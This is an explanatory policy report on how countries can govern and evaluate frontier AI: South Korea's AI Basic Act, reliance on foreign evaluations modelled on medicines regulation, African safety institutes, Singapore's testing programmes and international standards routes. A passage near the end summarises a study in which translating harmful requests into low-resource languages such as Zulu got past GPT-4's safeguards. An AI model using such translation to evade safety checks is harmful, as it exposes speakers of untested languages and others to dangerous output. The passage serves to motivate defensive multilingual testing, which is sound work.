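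Countries also copy from foreign laws. South Korea has AI companies, but none leads the field. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, so the government has someone to contact about a model built abroad.

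The act's maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea does have a safety institute that belongs to the International Network, so officials can ask specialists whether a developer's risk assessment is convincing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of South Korea, Singapore and six other jurisdictions, and warns that a commitment in an official document does not prove that anyone complies with it.

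### Relying on another country's evaluation

Medicines regulators have long saved work by using one another's assessments. Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria drug in Namibia, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has already assessed it. Under a WHO procedure that many countries use, the company confirms that the drug is the same one and lets the WHO share its confidential assessment reports with the Namibian regulator. The regulator then checks what depends on the country, such as whether the drug stays stable in the heat and whether the label suits local patients. It aims to decide within 90 days. The company has to tell the regulator if it later changes the drug or the manufacturing process.

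The WHO uses the term **reliance** when a regulator gives significant weight to someone else's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. **Recognition** goes further, because one authority accepts another's decision as its own. In **mutual recognition**, two authorities do this for each other, usually under a treaty. The EU and the United States, for example, accept each other's inspections of most factories that make medicines.

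The World Internet Conference's researchers rated countries on an indicator that combines mutual recognition of certificates with dispute settlement and enforcement across borders, and found stable arrangements in fewer than 30% of them. That figure is a poor measure of recognition, because a country can get an A for the indicator without recognising anyone's certificates.

A country that wanted to rely on Britain's AISI in the same way would have no approval to use, because AISI tests models but does not license them. AISI may also have promised the developer to keep some results confidential. The developer would have to agree to share the full report with other governments, as drug companies do.

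The comparison with medicines fails more seriously once a model changes. Every batch of a tablet has the same chemical composition, and a change to the formula triggers a new review. But a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards in an afternoon and keep selling it under the same name, so an earlier evaluation may no longer describe the product.

Open-weight models are harder still, because anyone can download and alter them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it further. Standard evaluations often missed the damage. A hospital in Nairobi could adapt a model that passed every test in London and unknowingly remove the protections those tests had confirmed.

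Governments could reduce these problems by tying each test result to an exact version of the model. For an open-weight model, evaluators can publish a digital fingerprint of the file they tested, and a buyer can check that its own copy matches. Any altered copy would need new tests. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, a country relying on the result needs the developer to promise to report significant changes, and a rule that the old result lapses when they happen. Drug regulators can enforce such duties by withdrawing a licence, but most countries have no comparable power over a foreign AI company. A government can still make notification a condition of its own purchases.

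When drug regulators doubt that foreign trial results apply to their own population, they can ask for a **bridging study**, a smaller trial that checks only the doubtful point. An AI regulator could similarly accept a foreign test of a model's hacking ability and repeat only the safeguard tests, using local languages.

Such a check would be affordable. About 300 test requests per language would show a failure rate below 1% if the model refused them all. Ten languages would then produce 3,000 answers, which native speakers could judge in 100 hours at two minutes each. Finding qualified readers in all ten languages may be harder than paying them.

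### Sharing the work of testing

Several medicines regulators in southern Africa assess some applications together, rather than only reading each other's reports. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began doing this in 2013. One country's staff write the first assessment, staff from other countries review it, and each government makes its own decision. A country that could not staff every speciality can still take part in a thorough review.

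The International Network does something similar for AI evaluation methods through its joint tests, though it does not review models for approval. Kenya is its only African member. Joining such bodies appears to be easier than working through them. In the World Internet Conference's figures, 14 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but only seven had them for exchanging information on risks and holding joint exercises.

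African researchers have proposed a shared institute for their continent that would test models developed in Africa, study risks that matter there, help governments respond and represent African priorities abroad (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*). They also propose an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. In a survey with data up to November 2023, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had all three of government policies, government actions and activity by groups outside government.

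The main practical obstacle is a lack of computing power. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it difficult to run large automated evaluations of frontier models. The institute would therefore have to negotiate access to machines elsewhere. This is manageable if a partner lends them, but the partner could later withdraw access.

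The African Union has given the idea some political support. Its 2024 AI strategy calls for technical standards to keep AI systems safe and secure across the continent, and for a yearly conference on the subject. A review of the strategy is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*.

Smaller projects have started in the meantime. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town launched a hub for AI safety, peace and security, with a three-year programme of research, training and policy work (ITWeb, *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates*, 2025). The hub is part of a British and Canadian aid programme and plans to build tools for detecting risks in several African languages (iAfrica, *UK Backs New AI Projects in Africa*). The centre in Eswatini also plans to work regionally, by developing shared assessment methods and a baseline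 report on African AI standards (The Standard, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). Neither has the continent-wide role that Segun and colleagues envisage.

Another option is to join an organisation with much broader membership than the International Network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference lists beneficial, safe and fair AI development among its purposes. Founding members get a seat, which few countries without leading developers have in the network. But a seat does little to help a country test models until the organisation has evaluators, access to models and an agreed method. If it develops methods, they may differ from those of the network, which China does not belong to. A country that buys both American and Chinese models would then have to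 work out whether two test reports mean the same thing.

### Singapore's testing programmes

Singapore has built its own small testing capability and focused on how companies use AI. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with software that companies can run on their own systems. The framework sets no pass mark. In 2023 the government added an evaluation sandbox, where developers, companies that use their models and outside testers jointly try out ways to evaluate generative AI. A pilot in 2025 matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms.

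Singapore's programmes test applications of AI, for example whether a bank's chatbot gives customers correct information, which depends on the bank's documents and instructions as well as on the model. The large government institutes concentrate instead on dangerous capabilities. Singapore can test applications without access to unreleased models or secrets about weapons, and the work gives testing firms experience they can use to sell their services abroad.

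Singapore is far richer than most countries that might follow its example. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and S$270 million to expanding its national supercomputing centre and related training. Most of that money is not for safety. A poorer country could still copy the method, since AI Verify's software is free. It could start with one sector in which the government is the main buyer.

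Singapore's tools are voluntary, so a company can ignore them or withhold a bad result. They have still given the country influence abroad. Singapore helped lead the network's joint tests, and it has published comparisons showing which parts of AI Verify correspond to NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can reuse much of the same evidence for all three.

### Three routes into international standards

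A country with useful test results needs a way to get them into the standards that others will copy. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups through which safety institutes could work: a plurilateral club of like-minded governments, an essentially bilateral group of the United States and China, and a multilateral group. The table gives Fort's ratings, where "responsiveness" means how quickly a group can write and revise a standard.

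| Route | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

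Countries without leading developers have an equal vote only on the third route. When Fort wrote, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, including countries such as Rwanda and the Philippines. But she notes that ISO normally revises its standards only every five years, and that most of the committee's members are general standards bodies without deep knowledge of AI. These bodies depend on experts at home, many of whom work for companies. She suggests that safety institutes become their main advisers, which would give even a small institute a say in a global standard.

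Fort thinks the routes can be combined. A small group could write a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42, after which Article 2.4 could also apply to it. Countries outside the group would then vote on a text that others had largely settled, after the best chance to change it had passed. A country with something the group needs has a better chance of joining the work early.

### Local languages and uses

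Some experts fear that a borrowed standard will not be applied in practice unless someone in the country can test against it. John Kamara, head of AICE Africa, argues that a country needs institutions able to evaluate and improve the systems it depends on. Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm where people use it. Her examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A ministry that adopted a foreign standard and accepted a foreign certificate would not learn of either problem.

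The opposing view is that too few people can evaluate frontier models for countries to repeat one another's work. AISI needed five months to build its hardest simulated network. If 50 countries each built one, they would occupy hundreds of specialists to learn roughly the same thing, since a model that can break into a network in one country can do so in another. Developers would also resist giving 50 governments access to unreleased models, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

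Whether a test is worth repeating depends on the language. A 2025 study cited by Capital FM found that AI models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only four of them consistently: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. An evaluator in London or Washington has little chance of noticing that a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of the others. Local uses raise the same difficulty, since only someone who knows how market traders keep their accounts can tell whether a credit model treats them fairly.

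Weak safeguards in one language can also endanger people who do not speak it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages with an ordinary online translator. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded with 79% of the requests. Developers have had three years to improve since then, so the figures do not describe current models. But the attacker does not need to know the language, so anyone, anywhere, can use this method in a language for which nobody has checked the safeguards.

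Testing in local languages adds to what the large institutes do, and they have their own reasons to want the results. A country such as Kenya or Eswatini could therefore offer reliable tests in languages that AISI cannot cover, in exchange for the results of cyber and biological tests that the country cannot run itself.

Even with the exchange, a developer may be slow to fix a fault that appears in a language with a million speakers, most of whom pay the developer nothing. A shared African institute could report the same fault on behalf of dozens of governments, and those governments could refuse to buy the model until the developer fixed it.
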